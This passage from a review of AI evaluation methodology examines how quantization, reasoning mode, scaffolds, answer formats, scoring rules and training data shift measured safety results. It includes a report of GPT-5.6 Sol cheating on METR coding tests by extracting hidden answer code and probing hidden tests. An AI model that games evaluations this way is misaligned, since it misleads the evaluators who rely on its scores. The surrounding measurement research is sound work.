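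The 8-bit models are a useful baseline for changes on individual prompts. Most of their responses differed in wording from the original models', and the label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts in Kaya's three models, yet the overall rate stayed the same. A few changed labels after quantization are therefore not evidence of a change in safety. The study covers only models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and it cut responses off at 128 tokens. The size of Qwen's shift is also uncertain. It was 6.2 points by the judge model's labels but 19.4 by Kaya's own, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33.

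Many operators now also reduce the precision of the key–value cache, where a model keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested this on eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found no precision that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of prediction error rose by only 3%, so a routine quality check could easily miss the problem.

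### Reasoning effort

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer directly or generate "thinking" text first, using the same weights. Two studies measured how often the models gave harmful answers in each mode. The first four rows come from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* and the last three from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025).

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) |
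|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

Thinking increased the harmful rate in every row, although the first study's result for the 8B model fell just short of statistical significance. The weights and precision stayed the same within each row, so the change can be attributed to thinking. Comparisons between rows are less reliable. The first study ran its two larger models at 4 bits and its two smaller ones at 16, so the smaller effect in the larger models could come from either size or precision. The 8B model had very different rates in the two studies, and differences in the prompts could account for much of that.

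*SafeRBench* (2025) found a less uniform pattern in the same family. Thinking made the smallest model and the 235-billion-weight model riskier, but made mid-sized models safer. The paper used its own prompts and risk scores, so the conflict with the table could come from the evaluation rather than the models.

More reasoning can also help. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text and varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b. Greater effort produced a larger share of safe responses at every text length, with the greatest improvement when the request was hardest to piece together. The model had to work out the request before it could refuse. An openly harmful request leaves less to work out, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly settle on refusing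 or complying early in the thinking text and stick to it. The effect of reasoning effort may therefore depend on the test items as well as the model. The studies also differ in what they changed, since the Qwen3 studies turned reasoning on or off while the GPT-oss study varied the amount.

### Comparing results from different settings

When one model was scored at temperature 0 and another at temperature 1, the only reliable way to make the scores comparable is to rerun at least one of the models so that the settings match. Subtracting a typical temperature effect does not work, because the effect differs in size, and sometimes in sign, between models. The same is true of quantization and reasoning effort.

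When nobody can rerun the models, known effect sizes give a rough idea of what is plausible. Turning on thinking moved the Qwen3 models by 2 to 11 points, and simple 4-bit rounding moved Kaya's Llama by about 10. A 3-point gap between two models that ran with different precision or reasoning settings could easily come from those settings. An 18-point gap is larger than most of these effects, but SmolLM3-3B's 17.5-point rise and the Aithos results show that a single inference setting can occasionally produce one that large.

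Two models run at different temperatures can also have the same average compliance rate but comply with different numbers of requests when an attacker retries. Suppose one model runs at temperature 0 and always complies with the same 5 of 100 requests. Another runs at temperature 1 and has a 5% chance of complying with each request on each attempt. Both score about 5% when the evaluator sends every request once. After ten attempts at each request, the first model has still complied with 5, while the second has complied at least once with about 40.

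Among the prompts in Larsen's data that ever produced full compliance, the median prompt needed an expected two attempts to do so. Measuring this directly takes many responses per prompt. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, however, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate results over many attempts from a few by modeling how success rates vary across items. With five attempts per item, their method predicted results over 60 attempts with less than half the error of a simple extrapolation. They tested it on mathematics and science questions, so its accuracy for rare safety failures is unknown.

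## Scaffolds, answer formats and scoring rules

A scaffold may rewrite a test item before the model answers it, and a change of answer format can turn a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one, whereas temperature, precision and reasoning effort don't change the item's wording. Scoring rules determine which replies count as safe. Evaluators can vary scaffolds, answer formats and scoring rules without retraining a model, so crossed designs work here too.

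Gringras used such a design to test six models on four benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third benchmark, drawn from XSTest and the similar OR-Bench, tests whether a model answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones. The fourth measures sycophancy with opinion questions from users who have already revealed their views. All but the third are multiple choice. The figures below come from the version of 1 October 2026, which supersedes earlier ones.

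The models answered each item directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model answer them, and a final call combines the answers. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored responses. The exclusions removed all of Gemini's sycophancy results, because the provider had served an older Gemini model for those items.

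| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct call (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat average changes of less than 2 points as practically zero, and both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that standard. But their averages include larger changes on individual benchmarks. The multi-agent scaffold raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer.

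Map-reduce also had mixed effects, lowering scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and raising them by 8.4 on the refusal benchmark. Part of that rise came from models refusing fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of them instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%, so a higher score on this benchmark does not always mean a safer model.

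### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a multiple-choice item asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum and lists four answers. The first map-reduce call receives the whole item and writes sub-questions, such as "How does the stomach digest gum?" Each worker call receives one sub-question without the four answers, so it treats the question as open-ended. The final call receives the original item, including its options, and the workers' replies, which it has to turn into a choice.

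Gringras traced the answer options through 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 items entering the scaffold (some items had none) but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. Gringras then built a variant that gave every worker the options and told it to consider them. Five models answered the same 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items under each condition.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
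|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore seem to be the main cause of Opus's loss and a smaller cause of GPT-5.2's, although the interval for GPT-5.2's share runs from 4 to 67%. Something else must explain Llama's loss. The variant also added an instruction to the workers' prompts, so it does not completely isolate the effect of the options.

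Longer reasoning probably does not explain the accuracy losses under map-reduce. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. On the same items, map-reduce lowered their accuracy by between 5.5 and 30 points.

The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can matter more than the number of calls it makes. In a separate experiment, Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of a direct call for all six models. Instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models became more likely to answer "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer. Similar instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores, with the largest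 gain, 18.7 points, for Llama. The scaffolds in the main experiment also had their own prompts, so their measured effects reflect both the software and the wording.

The name of a scaffold is therefore as vague as the label "4-bit" is for a quantized model, and two evaluators who both report using map-reduce could have changed very different things. Gringras also tested a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a software library for AI agents. The workers in this chain see the original question, unlike those in Gringras's own version. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, the LangChain version lowered accuracy by 4 points, while Gringras's own lowered it by 28.

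### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that went against the user's view.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
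| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus was the least sycophantic model when called directly but third with map-reduce, and its lead over Llama shrank from 38.0 points to 2.4. The interaction between model and scaffold is 35.6 points for this pair, so we can infer almost nothing about either model from the average scaffold effect.

An interaction this large can reverse the sign of an attribution, depending on which model is rerun. Suppose one evaluator had published Opus's score from a direct call (49.0%) and another had published Llama's with map-reduce (29.8%), a gap of 19.2 points. Rerunning Llama with a direct call would widen the gap to 38.0 points, so the difference in scaffolds would account for −18.8 points. Rerunning Opus with map-reduce would narrow the gap to 2.4 points, so the same difference would account for +16.8. The Shapley value averages these to −1.0, which makes the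 scaffold look irrelevant even though switching it changes each model's score by more than 16 points.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, while Llama did so for 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time on items where it passed these details on, and 46.0% of the time on the others. Across the five models, those that passed on such details more often also tended to have worse changes in sycophancy. This is suggestive, but Gringras found the pattern after the fact, and Opus might mention the user's politics mainly on items where it would have agreed with the user anyway. A direct test would remove these details from the sub-questions and rerun the same items.

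Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model that Gringras used to build the evaluation software, so small choices in the software might suit it. Without Opus, the average effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points, which is still clearly negative but shows that the size of the effect depends on which models are in the study.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Map-reduce turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for its workers, so Gringras tested the answer format separately. Five models answered 220 items in both formats. The items included two knowledge tests for comparison, one on facts about AI and one drawn from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects.

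| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The answer format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the facts about AI, where the difference is not distinguishable from zero. However, the scoring method changed along with the format, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Software extracted the chosen option from each multiple-choice answer and compared it with an answer key, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether open-ended answers were safe or correct. If the judge accepted some answers that the key would have marked wrong, open-ended scores would rise even if the models behaved no differently.

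Gringras's checks do not rule this out. In one, a language model reviewed 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found none that the judge had passed too leniently. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, more than enough to produce a difference of 4.8 points. In another, GPT-5.2 agreed with 90% of the original labels on 198 responses, but those responses came from the main experiment, not the open-ended answers. The open-ended score on MMLU was lower, so any leniency was not enough to raise every score. The judge could still have been lenient on the safety benchmarks, because each benchmark had its own grading instructions.

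To separate the two effects, the judge could also grade the multiple-choice answers, with each letter replaced by the text of the chosen option. Comparing the judge's labels with the answer key would then give the effect of the scoring method, and comparing the two formats under the same judge would give the effect of the format. The remaining combination, extracting an option from a free answer, is often impossible because the answer may not match any option.

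The format also changed the ranking on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 15 points in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus led by 15 in open-ended answers (75.0% to 60.0%). A judge equally lenient with both models could not have caused this reversal, but a judge may favor some models' writing, including that of models related to it.

### When the scoring rule changes the finding

An earlier version of Gringras's paper identified refusals by searching for keywords. The October version uses a language model as the judge, as Gringras had originally planned. The two methods agreed only weakly on 11,622 responses, with a kappa of 0.35, and they disagreed on four of five exploratory findings. One apparent change in DeepSeek's behavior was −14.2 points with keywords and +3.6 with the judge. The keyword method tended to misclassify the long reasoning that scaffolds produce as partial compliance.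 A scoring error that depends on the scaffold looks like an effect of the scaffold, even if the same scoring rule applies to every model.

Unreadable answers cause a similar problem. When the software cannot identify which option the model chose, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the answer as unsafe or exclude it. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, 3.4% of Gemini's answers through ReAct were unreadable, compared with 1.0% in direct calls. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 if they are excluded. For Opus with map-reduce, excluding them reduces the loss from 14.7 points to 10.7.

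In June 2026, a scoring rule made a much larger difference to a widely followed measure of capability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on them. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

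| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The three estimates come from the same data, so they differ only because of the scoring rule. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest and lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the attempts with cheating is not neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

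The scoring rule also affects Sol's rank. Transformer puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos when cheating counts as failure. Applying the same rule to every model does not remove the problem, because METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. The choice of rule therefore changes Sol's score more than the others'. The amount of cheating also depends on more than the weights, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks influence it.

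The appropriate rule depends on the question. A failed attempt usually suggests that the task was too hard, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve it honestly. METR's usual rule can therefore understate what the model could do, while counting cheating as success credits it with solving tasks it bypassed. For someone assessing whether the model follows instructions, the rate of cheating is the relevant measure. Two laboratories that chose different rules could publish very different scores for Sol even if they agreed on what it did in every attempt.

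### Shares of variance and reliability

Gringras also calculated how much of the variance across all responses each factor explained. The benchmark explained 15.1%, the scaffold 0.5%, the interaction of scaffold and benchmark 1.5%, and the interaction of model and benchmark 1.9%.

Scaffolds can matter even though they explain a tiny share of the variance. Each response is either safe or unsafe, and when about 74% are safe, the variance among individual responses is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The variance of the four average rates in the first table is only about 0.0009, less than half a percent of that. A drop of 7.3 points, or one more unsafe response in every 14, therefore explains little of the variance. In the data Hardy and colleagues collected on AI agents, the model explained only about 3% of the variance, because tasks and benchmarks differ so much in difficulty.

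Reliability is more useful for comparing models. It is the share of the variance in the models' scores that reflects differences likely to persist if the evaluator repeated the comparison with other tests of the same kind. It ranges from 0 to 1, and its square root is the correlation between the models' measured scores and their average scores across all such tests.

Gringras estimated the reliability of a single composite safety score over the four benchmarks at 0.251 (95% interval 0 to 0.879), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. At the bottom of the interval, the composite would give no information about which model is safer in general. At the top, the correlation would be about 0.94, good enough for most rankings. The result neither supports approving a model based on its composite score nor shows that composite scores are useless, because six models and four benchmarks provide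 little information about how much a model's standing changes from one benchmark to another.

### Generalizability theory

Reliability in this sense comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement. The theory divides the variation in scores into parts and asks which of them would change the result if the evaluator repeated the study under different conditions. Hardy and colleagues apply it to rankings of AI agents. If every model attempts $n_i$ tasks through each of $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

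$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{IM}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_a}}$$

The variance $\sigma^2_M$ measures how much the models differ on average over all scaffolds and tasks of the kind studied. It is the signal, and the other terms are noise. The second term in the denominator, $\sigma^2_{MA}$, is the interaction of model and scaffold, such as the one that moved Opus and Llama in opposite directions, and testing with more scaffolds averages it out. The third, $\sigma^2_{IM}$, is the interaction of model and task. It arises because models are good at different tasks, and testing on more tasks averages it out. The last, $\sigma^2_e$, covers chance and anything else specific to one attempt, and its contribution shrinks as the total number of attempts grows.

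The formula has no term for how hard the tasks are or how good the scaffolds are on average, because these cancel out when every model shares them.

Suppose the variance between models is 1, between model and scaffold 0.5, between model and task 0.8, and the residual 3.29. (The first three values are invented. The last is π²/3, which the standard statistical model for pass-or-fail results fixes in advance.) With 100 tasks and two scaffolds,

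$$R = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5/2 + 0.8/100 + 3.29/200} = \frac{1}{1.274} \approx 0.78$$

Almost all of the noise comes from the term for scaffolds, 0.25. The table shows what happens when the evaluator changes the design.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.91 |

Increasing the number of scaffolds from two to six would raise reliability from 0.78 to 0.91, while adding unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.80. Ten tasks with six scaffolds, which take only 60 attempts per model, would give higher reliability than unlimited tasks with two scaffolds. Collecting more responses to the same request also improves reliability only up to a limit.

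If the evaluator wants to rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, the interaction $\sigma^2_{MA}$ counts as signal instead of noise, as do the average differences between scaffolds. Suppose those average differences have a variance of 0.5 and the interaction of scaffold and task has a variance of 1. With 100 tasks, the signal is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, the noise is (0.8 + 1 + 3.29)/100 = 0.05, and the reliability is 0.98.

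### What Hardy and colleagues found

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 task attempts on nine AI agent benchmarks. The data covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds, though most combinations were missing. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of browsing real websites, it would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

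The study also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce results from scientific papers. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web from 0.004 to 0.577. The choice of scaffold probably also had more effect than the choice of model on which tasks an agent solved. Agents with different scaffolds but the same overall score may therefore fail on different tasks, which matters when an evaluator compares patterns of failure.

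Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks makes a general ranking more reliable. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. They also estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. These projections assume that the benchmarks measure something in common, which is less clear for a composite of bias, sycophancy and refusal scores.

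These results have several limits. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and people often develop a scaffold together with its benchmark. Reliability, like a share of variance, depends on which models are compared, and it is low when they are about equally good. The figures are for rankings, and Hardy and colleagues found lower reliability for the scores themselves on every benchmark, which matters for safety rules that set a maximum failure rate. All nine benchmarks test capability, so the figures may not hold for safety evaluations.

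Hardy and colleagues count each level of reasoning effort as a separate model, so GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort are two of the 54 models, and the "model" effect includes an inference setting. If part of $\sigma^2_M$ comes from effort, a reliable ranking of these 54 models may not reliably rank the weights. Effort can also affect the model-by-scaffold term. It mattered far more for GPT-6 Astra on one ARC-AGI-3 harness than on the other, and such a difference would appear in their analysis as several models reacting differently to a scaffold.

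An evaluator could avoid this by running each set of weights at every level of effort and giving effort its own term in the formula. The model term would then describe only the weights, but it would still combine the effects of the training data, training stages and seed. Running the finished models under more conditions cannot separate these effects.

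## Training data, training stages and training randomness

An evaluator can change the temperature and rerun a model in minutes, but testing a training choice requires training another model. Comparing already released models avoids this extra training, but those models usually differ in many training choices at once. To isolate one choice, researchers can copy a partly trained model and train the copies differently. They can also repeat a whole training run with the same recipe to measure how much the results vary.

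### The branching experiment

In a branching experiment, researchers copy one checkpoint, change one training choice in each copy, and keep every later stage identical. The copies start from the same weights, so nothing before the copying can explain a difference between the finished models.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used this design to test whether the last part of the pretraining data affects safety. They made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, taken after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, which added about 1% to its pretraining. The sources were ordinary web text, web text filtered differently, writing about norms and the behavior of AI models, safety text, mathematical web pages, and synthetic educational text. The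 safety text described harmful scenarios and contained unsafe draft answers with critiques or revisions.

All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of responses. Lu and colleagues ran these later stages with three seeds. They measured refusal on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, BeaverTails and the harmful part of XSTest.

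The preference pairs rewarded helpfulness, and refusal fell in every branch as a side effect. The paper calls this loss refusal erosion. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses,

$$\text{erosion} = R_{\text{after supervised fine-tuning}} - R_{\text{after the next stage}}$$

The table gives averages over the three sets of requests and includes a control trained without the extra 500 million tokens. The last column is the first column minus the second.

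| Last 500 million tokens | Refusal after supervised fine-tuning | Erosion (points) | Refusal after preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 37.8 | 49.8% |
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |

The safety branch refused slightly less often than the web branch after supervised fine-tuning, but its refusal rate was about 7 points higher after preference optimization. The difference in erosion between the branches was 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across the three seeds. This difference ranged from 3.3 points on AdvBench to 16.2 on XSTest.

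The safety branch trailed by 1.3 points before preference optimization and led by 6.9 after it. This 8.2-point change is an interaction between two training choices, like the interaction between temperature and weights for models A and B. Both branches had the same preference optimization, so the text in the final window accounts for the whole gap between the finished models. But the gap would not have appeared without a later stage that reduced refusal. An evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned checkpoints would have concluded that the final window hardly mattered.

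The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. Training on the safety text reduced erosion by 8.2 points compared with training on web text, and by 13.8 points compared with no extra training. Continued training on web text alone accounts for the 5.6-point difference.

### Controls for other explanations

The branches did not match perfectly after supervised fine-tuning. No branch differed significantly from the safety branch, but with three seeds each, only large differences would have been significant. An analysis of variance across all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, just above the 5% threshold of 3.1 for 18 models. But these early differences cannot explain the main result, because the safety branch started below the web branch and finished above it. Preference optimization also changed the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, so the safety branch did not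 keep its refusals simply by learning less.

The content of the window mattered. The differently filtered web text and the mathematical text gave no protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but had almost no overall effect, so the safety branch probably had not just memorized refusal phrases. The comparison with the synthetic educational text is less clear, because that text gave little protection on AdvBench, but its branch's overall refusal rate after preference optimization was not significantly different from the safety branch's.

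Repetition was another possible cause, because the safety text contained only 219 million distinct tokens and the branch went through it 2.3 times to reach 500 million. A branch that went through the text only once had almost the same erosion on XSTest (35.3 points, compared with 35.7) and slightly more on AdvBench (7.9, compared with 7.2).

To test the effect of data order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text and the same 500 million tokens of safety text, but in opposite orders.

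| Erosion (points) | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, harmful part | 34.8 | 50.7 |

Putting the safety text last reduced erosion by an average of 15 points across the three sets. A developer who published the contents of the training data but not their order would describe these two branches identically.

The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning replaced preference optimization. Lu and colleagues rewarded the web and safety branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

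The result was in the same direction for a second model family, Pythia, with erosion of 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. The two Pythia branches were less closely matched before preference optimization than those in the first family, with refusal rates of 79.6% for the safety branch and 84.3% for the web branch.

The effect shrank as the window became a smaller part of pretraining. The safety branch lost less refusal than the web branch, and the next table shows the difference when both forked from later checkpoints. The first value is 9.1 instead of 8.2 because these figures include test prompts that overlap with the safety text.

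| Pretraining before the fork | Window as a share of it | Reduction in erosion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4,001 billion tokens | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle value has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true value may be zero. Shrinking the window at the earliest fork gave a similar pattern, with a clear effect at 50 million tokens and almost none at 5 million. If the effect depends on the window's share of training, 500 million tokens of safety text would do little in a large commercial model. But developers often end pretraining with much larger windows. For example, the 100 billion tokens that followed Olmo 3's main pretraining were at least 1.7% of what came before.

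Keeping more refusals did not clearly make the model safer. A classifier's ratings of how harmful the responses were differed at most weakly between the web and safety branches. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on average on four capability tests.

### How much results vary between training runs

Lu and colleagues used three seeds for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and evaluation, but they pretrained only once and trained only once on each final window. Their standard deviations therefore leave out any variation from repeating those two stages.

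The results of even a short fine-tuning run can vary a good deal with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned two models on each of two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. Harmfulness rose substantially every time, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the same data, a Llama model with 1 billion weights complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. Random sampling at temperature 0.7 contributed to this 9-point spread.

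To separate the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning itself, the same paper kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model. Fine-tuning on the Llama answers with the same software and settings raised harmfulness much less, so most of the original increase came from the human-written answers rather than the procedure.

Repeating pretraining is expensive, but in *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released models that let others study repeated runs without paying for them. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 data recipes, each a pretraining corpus with a particular choice of sources, filters and mixing. At the largest size, 1 billion weights, they completed three runs per recipe, each on 100 billion tokens and with its own seed. On most capability tests, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs of the same recipe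 was as high as 2 percentage points.

Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can show which training data will work best for a larger one. Decision accuracy, their measure, is the share of pairs of data recipes that a small-model experiment ranks in the same order as the average of the three largest runs. Models with 150 million weights ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. All the models were base models without safety training, so the collection could not by itself show how much refusal varies between runs.

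### The twin design

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) added safety training to the three largest base models from each of the 25 data recipes. They ran the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization on each base model twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models (25 × 3 × 2). The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

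Each model gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the WildGuard classifier labeled the refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 responses that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the failure rates of every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts, even if one model fails more often overall.

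The comparison covers three kinds of model pair. "Twins" share a pretraining run and differ only in their post-training seed. Pairs of the second kind share a data recipe but come from separate pretraining runs, and pairs of the third kind share neither the recipe nor the run. The drop in correlation from the first kind to the second measures the effect of a new pretraining run, and the further drop to the third measures the effect of different data.

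Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues first measured how well each model agrees with itself. They split its 20 responses to each prompt into two halves and correlated the failure rates from the halves. If that correlation is $r_{\text{half}}$, the expected correlation between two full sets of 20 responses, called the model's reliability, is

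$$\rho = \frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

They then divided the measured correlation between models *a* and *b* by what sampling noise would allow:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

If the halves correlate at 0.90 for both models, the reliability is 1.80/1.90, or 0.947. A measured correlation of 0.93 between the models then becomes 0.93/0.947 = 0.98, so most of their disagreement was sampling noise. A measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81, and the remaining disagreement is real.

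The table gives the corrected correlations, averaged over the recipes. For prompts on which one model failed at least nine times in ten, the last column shows how often the other model did too.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | 95% interval | Same prompt reliably succeeds on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and recipe | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 | 60.9% |
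| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173 (95% interval 0.167 to 0.179). Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032 (0.024 to 0.043). The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million weights for one recipe, and twins again agreed much more closely than models from separate runs.

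Even models that share neither a pretraining run nor a recipe correlate at 0.779, partly because almost all models fail on some prompts and almost none fail on others. On one subset of prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract the average difficulty of each request and the average strength of the wording around it. The correlations fell to 0.946 for twins, 0.421 for models that share only a recipe, and 0.365 for models that share neither. The remaining failures are thus much more specific to a pretraining run than the original correlations suggest.

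A model's failure rates are specific enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for another model from the same run by finding the closest match in failure rates. They found the right run all 75 times, and 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases, though chance would give 4%. Recognizing a commercial model whose identity is hidden is harder because its post-training may also have changed.

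### Which training data the comparison varied

The study measured the small effect of data only across its 25 recipes. Many of these are filtered or mixed versions of the same web corpora. Testing a narrow range of data makes data look unimportant, just as testing a narrow range of temperatures makes temperature look unimportant. Models from one recipe with an unusually strict filter, which kept only the top 3% of documents, correlated at only 0.647 with models from other recipes.

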